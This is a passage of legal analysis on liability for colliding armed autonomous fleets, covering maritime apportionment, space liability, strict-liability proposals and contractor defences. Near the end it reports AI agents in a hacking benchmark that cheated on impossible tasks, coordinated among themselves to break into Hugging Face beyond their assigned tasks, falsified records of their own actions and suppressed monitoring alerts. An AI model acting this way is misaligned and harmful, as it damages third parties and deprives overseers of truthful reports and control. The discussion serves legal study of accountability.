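Oyarzábal wants the Commission to treat concurrent causes and the victim's contribution as limits on compensation in every field. Unlike the rapporteur, he argues that the causal test cannot be separated from the primary rule that the state broke. If he is right, C's case against A could be easier or harder depending on whether C relies on the ban on force or on the duty of due regard. He also supports the rapporteur's proposal for a safeguard against crippling compensation, which would matter most to a small state that had to pay all of a larger state's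 debt.

### The rule for colliding merchant ships

Maritime lawyers have long divided losses between two careless parties. Under the 1910 Brussels Collision Convention, each ship is liable in proportion to its fault. If nobody can establish the degrees of fault, or if they appear equal, the ships share the liability equally. If the collision was an accident or its cause remains in doubt, each side bears its own loss.

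Under the convention, an innocent cargo owner can recover from each ship only that ship's share of the loss, but if someone dies or is injured, each ship at fault owes the full amount and can claim a contribution from the other. The convention also applies when one ship damages another without touching it, by a bad manoeuvre or by ignoring the regulations.

These rules do not bind A and B, because the convention excludes warships and government ships used only for public service. Its rule on property also conflicts with the Guiding Principles. A tribunal that followed the convention by analogy would have each state pay C only its own share for the tanker, but would let the families of any dead sailors claim full compensation from either state.

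### A worked division

If the tribunal finds both states in breach and puts the fault at 40% for A and 60% for B, A recovers 60% of its $200 million loss, or $120 million, from B and bears the remaining $80 million itself. C recovers its $120 million loss from both states, $48 million from A and $72 million from B.

Once everyone has paid, A has borne $128 million of the $320 million total loss (the $80 million plus the $48 million), or 40%, and B has borne $192 million, or 60%. If C collects its whole $120 million from B, the result can still be the same. B would then have recourse against A for $48 million and could deduct that from the $120 million it owes A.

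The two liability rules produce different results only if one of the states does not pay. Suppose no court has jurisdiction over B and B refuses to pay anyone. C then receives $48 million if A owes only its share, and $120 million if A owes the whole loss. The table shows who ends up bearing the loss, in millions of dollars.

| Outcome | A bears | B bears | C bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states pay | 128 | 192 | 0 |
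| B pays nothing, A owes only its share | 248 | 0 | 72 |
| B pays nothing, A owes the whole | 320 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, A bears the entire loss although it was less at fault than B, and its claim against B for $192 million ($120 million for its fleet and $72 million for the tanker) goes unpaid. This is harsh on A, but somebody has to bear the risk that B will not pay, and the only other candidate is C, whose tanker happened to be passing. A seems the better choice because it was careless and C was innocent. A can also protect itself more easily than C can, for instance by making an agreement with B before it sends its fleet into the same waters.

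### Where the percentages could come from

A tribunal cannot derive a 40/60 split from the engineering evidence, because neither system was defective on its own. Causation does not support that split either. If engineers corrected the two fleets' response rules one at a time, the first correction would prevent the whole loss and the second would add nothing, whichever order they chose. Averaging over the two possible orders credits each state with half. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value and use it to divide a result that several players produced together.

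Causation alone therefore supports an equal split, and a tribunal needs another reason to depart from it. The obvious one is how far each state fell short of the care it owed. On that basis B is more at fault, because its vehicles could not recognise a warning shot and did not wait before firing, and because its response was more disproportionate to the provocation than A's was.

B would reply that A's vehicles approached, probed and fired first, and that A let them do so without an officer's approval. This is why A's share would be as high as 40%. The percentages also depend on what each navy could have known. If A had tested against a simulated fleet that returned fire, and B had run no such test, A's share should fall.

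These reasons are too vague to justify 60% rather than 55% or 65%, and each ten points of fault moves $32 million between the two states. Judges in ship collision cases have the same problem, but they can compare each ship's conduct with detailed rules on lights, speed and who must give way, and with more than a century of decisions. No comparable rules exist for armed unmanned fleets. If both navies also keep their test records secret, the tribunal may have little basis for any split except half each. A would then recover $100 million from B, and A and B would each pay C $60 million.

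Equal division is simple, but it can be very unfair to a party that was only slightly at fault. American courts, which did not follow the 1910 convention, divided collision losses equally until 1975, when the Supreme Court abandoned the practice in a case about a tanker that had run onto a sandbar. The trial judge had put 75% of the fault on the ship and 25% on the Coast Guard, for failing to maintain a light, but under the old rule each had to bear half the loss. Equal shares are a reasonable fallback for A and B if the evidence doesn't show how to divide the fault. But a tribunal that can see a clear difference in care between the two navies should divide the loss accordingly, even if the percentages are rough.

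## Paying for harm without proof of fault

A tribunal can divide a loss by fault only if somebody was at fault, and sometimes nobody was. The navy whose malfunctioning fleet sank two warships in innocent passage may have tested its vehicles well. If so, on the lenient reading of the Charter, the state that lost the ships has no claim under the ILC Articles, but strict liability would give it one.

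General international law does not require states to pay for harm from lawful but dangerous activities without proof of fault. States have accepted strict liability only by treaty. The International Law Commission's *Draft principles on the allocation of loss* (2006) notes that they accept it for themselves "essentially in the case of outer space activities". In other fields, treaties mostly make the operator, usually a company, pay.

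In a claim against the Soviet Union over a crashed satellite, Canada argued that absolute liability, a form of strict liability with almost no defences, had become a general principle for all high-risk activities because so many treaties contain it. Using armed autonomous vehicles would presumably count as such an activity. But the claim was settled, so no court ruled on the argument. The treaties could equally support the opposite conclusion, since states may have written absolute liability into them because it would not otherwise have applied.

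### The Space Liability Convention

The *Convention on the International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), usually called the Space Liability Convention, is the main model for a rule about machines. It makes the "launching state" liable, meaning a state that launches an object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, points out that a single satellite may have four or more launching states. The victim can claim full compensation from any of them.

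What the victim has to prove depends on what the object hit:

- **On the ground, or an aircraft in flight (Article II).** The launching state is absolutely liable.
- **Another state's space object, away from the earth's surface (Article III).** The launching state pays only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of people for whom it is responsible.
- **A third state, when two states' objects have damaged one another (Article IV).** Both states are liable for the whole. Their liability is absolute if the third state suffered damage on the ground or to an aircraft, and depends on fault if it lost a space object of its own. The two states then share the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish the degrees of fault.

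The only defence to absolute liability is that the claimant, or someone it represents, caused the damage intentionally or by gross negligence. A state cannot use this defence if the activity that caused the damage broke international law.

Pedrazzi calls absolute liability "quite unique in international law" and links it to the victims' innocence. The convention does not protect the launching state's own nationals or foreigners who take part in the launch. Mauri, in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), explains the fault rule in the same way. Two states with satellites in orbit have both created the danger, unlike people on the ground, so it seemed fairer to make liability between them depend on fault.

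The procedure for claims is weaker than the rule on liability. Only states can bring claims, and they must normally do so within a year of the damage or of identifying the launching state. If negotiations do not settle the claim within a year, either side can demand a three-member commission. Under Article XIX, the commission's award binds the parties only if they have agreed to that, although Mauri describes it as binding. Otherwise it is a recommendation that they must consider in good faith.

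### Cosmos 954 and the collision over Siberia

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Soviet government had given Canada no warning. Canadian teams searched for the debris until October. All but two of the fragments they recovered were radioactive, some lethally, but nobody was hurt.

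Canada's statement of claim, published with the *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), shows how absolute liability helps a victim. The Soviet ambassador had said that the reactor was designed to be completely destroyed on re-entry. Canada did not have to investigate why the design failed or whether the engineers were to blame. It had to prove where the debris came from, which was easy because one fragment had Cyrillic lettering and Soviet officials admitted the origin. It also had to argue that contaminated land was "damage to property". According to Pedrazzi, that point remained doubtful until the UN General Assembly declared in 1992 that compensation should include the cost of search and clean-up.

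The operation cost Canada about C$14 million, but it claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall*, an analysis of the case, explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on its staff and equipment anyway. In 1981 the Soviet Union paid C$3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the full cost. The settlement contains no admission of liability. Under absolute liability, the two governments did not need to argue about fault, but they still had to bargain over the amount, and negotiations did not begin until almost a year after the claim.

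The fault rule for collisions was tested on 10 February 2009, when a dead Russian satellite, Cosmos 2251, and a working American commercial one, Iridium 33, collided over Siberia. According to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*, Russia said its satellite could not manoeuvre and Iridium should have moved its own. It added, correctly, that no rule had obliged it to dispose of a dead satellite. Iridium replied that it had no duty to avoid a collision even if it knew one was coming. The information was contradictory and tracking data for that region of orbit were poor, so neither side could prove fault. No state has pursued a claim, according to LiveLaw's *Liability Without Accountability*.

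Nine months before the collision, Pedrazzi warned in an article that fault would be hard to judge in orbit because there were no clear standards of diligence. Armed unmanned fleets also lack such standards, so fault is hard to judge there too.

The law therefore returns to fault when two machines interact, for reasons of both fairness and logic. Strict liability depends on whose object caused the damage, and in a collision both objects did. If each state owed compensation for everything its satellite helped to cause, each would owe the other for the other's whole loss. A tribunal would then need some further basis for deciding who finally pays, and fault is the usual one.

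### Nuclear operators and the 2006 principles

Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the company that operates a nuclear plant is liable for an accident without proof of fault. The conventions also "channel" liability to the operator, so a victim cannot sue the firm that supplied a faulty valve, even if the valve caused the accident. In exchange, the operator's liability is usually capped. The Vienna Convention originally let states set this cap as low as $5 million, and a 1997 protocol raised the minimum to roughly $400 million at the exchange rates of the time. The operator must carry insurance or other financial security.

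Channelling gives victims a single defendant who has the money to pay, up to the cap. For weapons, State C would not have to find out which contractor wrote the software in B's vehicles. But channelling protects suppliers from claims by the people they harm, and a cap leaves victims of a very large accident without full compensation unless a government adds funds.

The nuclear conventions are not an encouraging precedent for holding armed forces liable without proof of fault. Both exempt the operator from liability for accidents caused directly by armed conflict or hostilities. Another convention, signed in 1962, would have made the operators of nuclear-powered ships absolutely liable and treated a state as the operator of its own warships. The United States and the Soviet Union, which had nuclear navies, objected to including warships, and the convention never entered into force.

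The International Law Commission's 2006 principles apply to other hazardous activities, such as running a chemical plant near a border. They deal with accidents that happen even though the state took the care the law requires to prevent them. Under an earlier draft, the state itself could be liable to compensate victims of a lawful but risky activity. The final version puts primary liability on the operator, without requiring proof of fault. It allows limits on the amount, recommends industry or state funds to cover the rest, and does not set the state's share. The principles are not binding, and the Commission did not try to establish which parts were already customary law.

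The Commission defines the operator as whoever commands or controls the activity. The operator of an armed fleet is the navy, so the state would pay after all. But the Commission had in mind activities that are "essential for economic development and beneficial to society", and few neighbouring states would see a patrol of missile-armed vehicles that way.

### Three proposals for weapons

No treaty imposes strict liability for weapons, but several lawyers have proposed it. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) proposed making a state that fields an autonomous weapon strictly liable for the weapon's serious violations of IHL, such as sinking a cruise ship. She would treat these violations as torts, civil wrongs for which victims can claim money. Few individuals can afford to sue a foreign state, and governments often have political reasons not to, so independent "International Representative Plaintiffs"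 could bring claims on victims' behalf, ideally before a special tribunal. The state would have a defence if it proved that the victim knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

This first version of Crootof's rule may not cover the accidents for which victims most need it. If IHL tolerates honest and reasonable errors, a careful state whose weapon mistakes a cruise ship for a warship may not have violated IHL, and the rule would not apply. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) avoids this problem by extending the idea to lawful but unintended harm. In *Implementing War Torts*, Crootof (2023) argues for a permanent regime for civilians harmed in armed conflict, because one-off bodies such as the claims commission proposed for Ukraine help only some victims.

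In *Avoid or compensate?* (2009), Ronen had already considered lawful harm from every kind of weapon. IHL lets an army bomb an ammunition depot even if it knows that people living nearby will probably die, as long as the attack is proportionate and the army takes precautions. Those people or their families then bear the loss. Ronen examines a rule that would make the attacking party compensate civilians for such incidental injuries. She calls this "quasi-strict" liability because the payer has done nothing unlawful. She supports the rule conditionally, concluding that if the moral commitment to victims justifies it, states would still have to adjust it to its practical effects, including changes in how armies fight.

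Mauri's proposal, "killer pays", is the narrowest. It takes its name from the "polluter pays" principle of environmental law and its structure from the Space Liability Convention. The deploying state would compensate the victims when its autonomous weapon hit a person or object it should have spared and nobody was at fault. Mauri calls these cases "false positives". If the state was at fault, the ordinary law of responsibility would apply. The treaty he proposes would also set strict testing requirements and let victims claim directly from a commission or in national courts.

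A victim of an unlawful choice of target would therefore have a claim whether or not the state had been careful. This works best if the victim can bring both claims in the same forum and does not have to guess which will succeed.

Mauri also considered whether courts could reach a similar result without a treaty. In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), a school shooting case, the European Court of Human Rights found that Finland had violated the right to life because the authorities had not confiscated the killer's lawfully held gun. It ruled this way even though the authorities could not have known of a real and immediate danger. A court could interpret a state's duty of care over its weapons just as broadly. Mauri prefers a treaty because this reading strains existing law. It also would not apply to the United States, Russia, China or Israel, which have not accepted the jurisdiction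 of such bodies.

### The case for strict liability

The main practical advantage of strict liability is that a victim does not have to prove that anyone was careless or work out why the machine acted as it did. Crootof thinks it will be nearly impossible to show that a particular person failed to take care in building or using an autonomous weapon, or that this failure caused the harm. The advantage is greatest when a navy keeps its logs and test records secret, because under a fault-based rule the navy would benefit from that secrecy.

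Crootof also argues that a fault rule gives a navy a reason to be careful on each patrol, but no reason to ask whether it should send so many. Suppose, as an invented example, that well-tested vehicles wrongly hit a ship once in every 1,000 patrols and do $50 million of damage each time. Each patrol then causes an average of $50,000 in damage to other people. Under a fault rule, a navy that met the standard for testing pays none of this and may send out patrols of little military value. Under strict liability, it would have a reason to cancel any patrol that was not worth the extra $50,000, and more reason to protect its vehicles from hackers. The argument assumes that navies respond to costs as businesses do, but a government that has spent billions on a fleet may hardly notice these payments.

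Strict liability might also make it easier for states to pay, because paying would not imply guilt. Crootof suggests that governments resist moral blame more than the expense. The United States compensated the families of the Iran Air victims without accepting legal responsibility. Between 2001 and the spring of 2007, it also paid about $32 million to injured civilians and bereaved families in Afghanistan and Iraq. Germans resented Article 231 of the Treaty of Versailles as a "war guilt clause", although its legal purpose was to make Germany liable for losses.

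The satellite case gives this argument mixed support. The Soviet Union did pay, but it would not acknowledge liability even under a rule that implied no blame. Voluntary payments are also weak evidence that states would accept a duty to pay, because they let a government choose whom to pay and how much, and a treaty would take that choice away.

### Objections

The most serious objection is that states will not sign. Crootof herself cites a count of more than a dozen treaties on environmental liability, few of which have entered into force. Mauri admits that the first states to deploy autonomous weapons might stay out of his treaty. Liability for space objects was easier to agree on in 1972, because few states launched anything and nobody launched satellites to destroy things on the ground. A state that expects to use many autonomous weapons would expect to pay far more than it received.

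The cost also depends on how much harm the rule covers. In *War Hazards Compensation for Civilians*, Hathaway and Squires (2026) report that more than 400,000 civilians have died as a direct result of the wars waged by the United States and its allies since 2001. A duty to compensate for lawful wartime harm on that scale would be very expensive. A treaty limited to peacetime accidents that injure uninvolved states seems more realistic. It would cost little in most years, and it would also protect the naval powers' own merchant ships.

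A fixed duty to pay could also let a rich state kill unlawfully and settle the matter with money. Mauri answers that states would still owe a duty of care, so a state that skipped its tests and paid for the resulting harm would be at fault and subject to the ordinary rules of responsibility. This is legally correct, but a victim who has already been fully compensated has little reason to spend years proving carelessness, which might then never come to light. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring an independent investigation after every accident, whether or not the state has paid.

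Strict liability can also give the injured side less reason to take care. Suppose A could spend $5 million on trials against a simulated foreign fleet, cutting its chance of losing its $200 million fleet by ten percentage points. The trials are worth $20 million to A if it bears the loss itself. If B has to replace the fleet whether or not A holds the trials, A saves nothing by holding them. Crootof's defence of contributory fault would restore A's incentive, but the tribunal would then have to examine A's trials, and so would be judging fault again. The objection is much weaker when the injured party is a passing tanker, whose crew can do almost nothing about vehicles it cannot see.

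Finally, a victim must still prove whose machine did the damage. Canada had a fragment with Russian lettering, whereas the remains of a missile may lie on the seabed, and neither navy may want to help identify them. A separate 1975 treaty requires launching states to register their space objects, but a navy would not want to register vehicles it is trying to hide.

Sabotage is easier to deal with, at least for the victim. In the case of the poisoned fleet that fired on a cruise ship, a rule copied from the Space Liability Convention would make the deploying state pay, because interference by another state is not a defence. The deploying state would then have to pursue the saboteur. This is hard on a navy that took good care of its software, but the passengers and their families did nothing to create the risk.

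### A space-style rule for the two fleets

If A, B and C had a treaty modeled on the Space Liability Convention, it would treat armed autonomous vehicles like satellites and bystanders like people on the ground. The state that lost two warships to a malfunctioning fleet would benefit most, provided the treaty counted crewed warships as bystanders. It would recover the value of its ships and compensation for its sailors without proving that anyone had been careless.

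C's position is almost as good, but the treaty would need careful wording. Article IV applies when one state's object damages another's and a third state suffers damage "thereby". The missile that hit C's tanker had missed A's vehicles, so the damage to the tanker did not result from the damage to the fleet. If the treaty copied Article IV literally, C might have an absolute claim only against B, the missile's owner. If it instead covered any encounter between two states' vehicles, C could collect its $120 million from either A or B without proving that either had breached a duty. A and B would share that sum according to their fault, or pay $60 million each if nobody could establish fault.

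A's own $200 million loss would fall under the fault rule, so A would have to prove that B was careless, just as it would without a treaty. The equal division in Article IV covers only what the two states owe to a third. If both navies kept their records secret and nobody could prove fault, A would recover nothing, as happened to the owner of Iridium 33. A would then bear $260 million of the $320 million total loss, and B would bear $60 million.

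The weapons proposals would help A even less. Crootof and Ronen want to compensate civilians, but A lost military equipment. Mauri's rule covers targets that a weapon should have spared, whereas B's vehicles fired at armed vehicles that had just shot towards them. It also covers accidents that were nobody's fault, but both navies had neglected obvious tests. The tanker's owners might succeed under one of these proposals, but if it is limited to armed conflict, they would first have to show that a clash of a few minutes counts as armed conflict.

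A would gain more from a treaty that also set rules for encounters, like the incidents agreement Horowitz and Scharre proposed. A would then have to prove only that B's vehicles broke a written rule, which is much easier than proving that B's engineers were careless.

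## What the companies that build the systems answer for

If a private company wrote the rule that made B's vehicles return fire, A has to prove carelessness by engineers who do not work for B. The ILC Articles bind only states, so A and the owner of C's tanker would both have to sue the company in a national court to get money from it.

A foreign government may sue in American courts. Mexico did so, seeking billions of dollars from American gun makers whose weapons had reached its drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. A 2005 statute shields gun makers from most suits over crimes other people commit with their products, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers helped dealers break the law. That statute does not cover armed underwater vehicles, but their developers have other defences. A also has to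 show first that the developer did something wrong.

### A defect that appears only in a pair

In a negligence claim, the injured party must prove that the developer owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss as a result. A product liability claim usually doesn't require proof of carelessness, but it does require a defective product. That requirement is hard to apply when two systems were dangerous only in combination and no company sold them together.

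American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks. Under that test, a court can examine each product separately and may find both defective because each lacked a simple safeguard, such as a pause before B's vehicles returned fire. B's developer could reply that a navy may want a vehicle that shoots back at once. A pause can prevent an accidental fight, but it may also cause the navy to lose to a real enemy, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the military on that choice.

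*Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019) is the closest American authority on products that are dangerous only in combination. Manufacturers had delivered pumps, turbines and other equipment to the US Navy without asbestos. The Navy added asbestos parts, and sailors fell ill. The Supreme Court held that under maritime law a manufacturer must warn users when its product requires a part that makes the whole dangerous, it knows or has reason to know of the danger, and it has no reason to believe the users will realise it. The court rejected a wider duty to warn of every foreseeable combination. An underwater vehicle does not require a foreign fleet to work, so B's developer probably had no duty under *DeVries* to warn about A's vehicles. But it knew how its own product behaved, and should have told the navy that the vehicles would treat a warning shot as an attack.

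A system may also have several developers. One company may train a general model, another may adapt it for naval use, and a third may build the vehicle. The company that trained the model can say it never chose the response rule, and the vehicle's builder can say it never saw the training data.

B might pay A and then try to recover the money from its supplier, but recovery would depend on their contract, and B's officers tested and accepted the vehicles. A has a similar problem with its own supplier. If A were the United States, its procurement rules would generally make it bear the loss of its own property from a defect that shows up after delivery.

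### The shields of American military suppliers

In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off the coast of Virginia during a training exercise, and its co-pilot, David Boyle, drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a supplier of military equipment is not liable under state law for a design defect if:

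1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to those specifications; and
3. the supplier warned the United States about dangers in using the equipment that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that federal law protects the government's discretionary decisions from damages suits. A jury that made the supplier pay for the same decision would be reviewing it indirectly, and the supplier would pass the cost back to the government in its prices.

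If B were the United States and its naval officers had written down and approved a response rule, the developer could easily meet the first condition for that rule. The defence is weaker for behaviour that a system learned in training. A contract may require a vehicle to defend itself and to classify 95% of test objects correctly, without specifying how it should respond to a warning shot. The first condition is meant to ensure that a government officer, and not only the contractor, considered the design feature in question. An officer who approved such a contract may never have considered how the vehicles would respond to warning shots.

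The court included the third condition so that suppliers would have no reason to hide risks, but the condition depends on what the supplier actually knew. A company that never tested its vehicles against an unfamiliar fleet has nothing to disclose, so it may keep a defence that a more thorough competitor would lose if it found the problem and stayed silent.

Another legal protection blocked the families of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 when they sued the United States and several companies involved in building Aegis, the air-defence system of the *Vincennes*. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed both sets of claims. Congress has barred claims against the government that arise from the combatant activities of the armed forces in time of war. The court applied this bar even though the crew had made a mistake, and extended the protection to the companies.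 It reasoned that soldiers in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, and that allowing suits against the manufacturers would impose that duty indirectly.

*Koohi* is the nearest precedent for a weapon system that takes part in a misidentification, and it is discouraging for victims. But the exception it applied covers only a "time of war." Although the judges did not require a declaration of war, they understood the phrase to mean a series of significant hostile encounters that followed from a deliberate government decision. A clash of a few minutes that no government decided on does not fit that description, so the exception might not block a claim by the owner of C's tanker, who would then have to overcome only *Boyle*. *Hencely v. Fluor*, which reached the Supreme Court, concerned whether a contractor keeps this kind of protection when it has disobeyed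 the military's instructions. A developer that delivered what the navy approved is in a stronger position than such a contractor.

Secrecy can end a case before a court considers either defence. In 1987 missiles from an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. One sailor's estate sued the companies behind the ship's defences, which included the Phalanx, an automatic gun for shooting down missiles. The government invoked its privilege to withhold state secrets, and in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics* (1991) an appeals court upheld the dismissal of the suit because the estate could not prove its case without classified information. Anyone suing over B's response rules would need the same kind of information.

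The government can also promise to pay in the developer's place. A 1958 statute allows American agencies to indemnify contractors against unusually hazardous risks. This is much better for the victim than *Boyle*, because somebody pays. The developer still has little financial reason to take more care, unless the contract gives it one. The promise also has to be explicit. Chemical companies that made the herbicide Agent Orange for the war in Vietnam contributed to a $180 million settlement with veterans. Two of them asked the government to reimburse them, and in 1996 the Supreme Court ruled against them because it found no such promise in their contracts.

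### European rules and military products

The EU's AI Act requires companies that build AI systems to meet duties such as managing risks, keeping records and allowing for human oversight. It does not apply to systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by private companies or armies. If a company sells a general model to both hospitals and navies, the Act covers its civilian uses but not the military version. A could not have won damages under the Act anyway, because public authorities enforce it with fines.

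The new Product Liability Directive covers compensation and settles an old dispute by counting software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, so vehicles already at sea fall under the older rules. A court can presume the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

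In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after sale and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use together with it. That wording comes closer than American law to addressing the problem of two interacting systems, but it would be a stretch to say that B uses a foreign navy's vehicles "together with" its own.

The directive has no exclusion for military products or defence like the one in *Boyle*. A manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but a navy's specifications are contract terms, not law. The manufacturer can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though published warnings about machines that escalate against each other make that hard. A member state might invoke Article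 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to protect its arms industry. That article allows measures that a state considers necessary to protect its essential security interests connected with arms production.

The larger obstacle is that the directive covers only some kinds of loss. Only human beings can claim under it, and it excludes property they use exclusively for professional purposes, so it doesn't cover A's fleet or the damage to C's tanker. A sailor injured by the missile could claim if the law of an EU country governed the case. For other losses, claimants must rely on each country's negligence law. The European Commission proposed a directive in 2022 to make such claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

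### Crimes and intent

The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and its statute normally requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the intent must concern a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. Such intent would be even harder to prove for an engineer who wrote the software a year earlier.

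Suppliers can be guilty of a crime if they know their customer is using their product to commit it. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had sold poison gas to the SS, because it found that he knew the SS was using the gas to murder people. Nobody at either developer in the story of the two fleets knew anything comparable. If members of the tanker's crew had died, a national prosecutor might consider a charge of negligent homicide, which doesn't require intent to kill. The prosecutor would have to show that an identifiable person or, in some countries, the company's management had been seriously careless.

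The same difficulty arises with computer crime. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) observes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into a company even though no human had intended it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began experiments in which tens of thousands of AI agents, running on several models, attempted hacking exercises from a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack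 on Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models and datasets.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Some of the benchmark's exercises were unintentionally impossible, and agents that received one usually looked for a way to cheat. Within hours the group could produce the correct answer to any exercise. But the agents believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so hundreds of agents seem to have broken into a company because of a mistaken belief. They had also recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

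The agents divided the work among themselves. One of them, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. Some agents risked their own tasks on experiments so that the others could learn from the results. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the board had joined the attack, and about 60% of the messages concerned it. Looking for one defective agent would be as fruitless as looking for one defective vehicle in the clash between A and B. But a single company ran all the agents, so a court does not have to divide the harm between two developers.

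METR's account has limits that a court would notice. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. These were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact information, though METR says it knows of no important redaction that the text doesn't mention. In roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agents under investigation had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. This is a reason to doubt that digital logs will make machines easier to investigate than soldiers, as some lawyers hope.

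OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI wrote to it the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alert followed on 19 July. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day. Activity leading up to the breach had begun in May, and OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It also acknowledged that the models lacked some of the safeguards on its public products.

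These facts would support a negligence claim, since they concern what the company could have foreseen and how closely it monitored its systems. They are less useful for a product liability claim. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A model that was never put on the market may not count as a product under liability law. Unreleased models often have the fewest safeguards, so negligence law and hacking statutes would have to cover the more dangerous stage of development.

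### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Hugging Face has the most obvious claim, but its head, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that it would not take legal action for now. Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026) quotes him as wanting a way to keep companies "accountable" when their mistakes lead to cyberattacks. Other parties went to court.

On 29 September Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's computer-fraud statute and engaged in unlawful and unfair business practices. It alleges that employees or officers caused the intrusion "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness", partly because OpenAI had disabled cyber safeguards and set tasks that the agents could not solve as intended (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI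 hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). LASST seeks an injunction against unauthorised access to computers, but not damages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

LASST must show it has a right to sue, because the agents did not attack it. It says it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so LASST's right to sue is arguable.

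The complaint also relies on a Californian law, AB 316, which stops a defendant from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. The law keeps developers from disowning what their systems do, roughly as the rule of attribution does for states. OpenAI can still raise other defences, such as arguing that its conduct did not cause the loss or that it could not have foreseen the attack.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in the same court on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance (an unlawful interference with the rights of the general public) and of deceiving people with its promises about safety. He asks the court to order changes in the company's practices and to make it give up profits from risky practices. The filing also cites OpenAI's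 October report that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta called the attack one of "80 known incidents" and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety.

OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also pointed to its published technical reports and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak defence to negligence, because it also shows that the danger was well known. It is more relevant to the request for an order, since an order against one company would leave its competitors free to continue. Fifteen states had already demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General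 Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Neither lawsuit had led to a reported ruling by early December 2026.

The Hugging Face case shows that many agents can carry out an attack that no person chose while the people in charge remain unaware for days, although neither side was a state and Hugging Face did not strike back with its own agents. A court in San Francisco may soon decide what a developer owes in that situation. The ruling would only partly apply to B's supplier, because OpenAI was running its own test and cannot say that a government approved the design. LASST's complaint also mentions intrusions at Australian government websites, which come closer to an international dispute. Australia could ask the United States whether it regulates its developers carefully enough.

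### Whose knowledge counts

LASST has to prove knowledge or wilful blindness, and no employee watched the agents break in. A Singapore court dealt with a similar problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a dispute over money. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program. On 19 April 2017, after an oversight by Quoine's staff, the exchange stopped receiving its usual price quotations. The platform calculated that some customers could no longer cover their loans and automatically bought currency on their behalf. B2C2's offers were almost the only ones left. Its programmer had set a fallback price for an empty market of ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the going rate. The programs made 13 trades, in which B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,092 bitcoin. No person at either company had chosen those trades, and both programs had followed their instructions.

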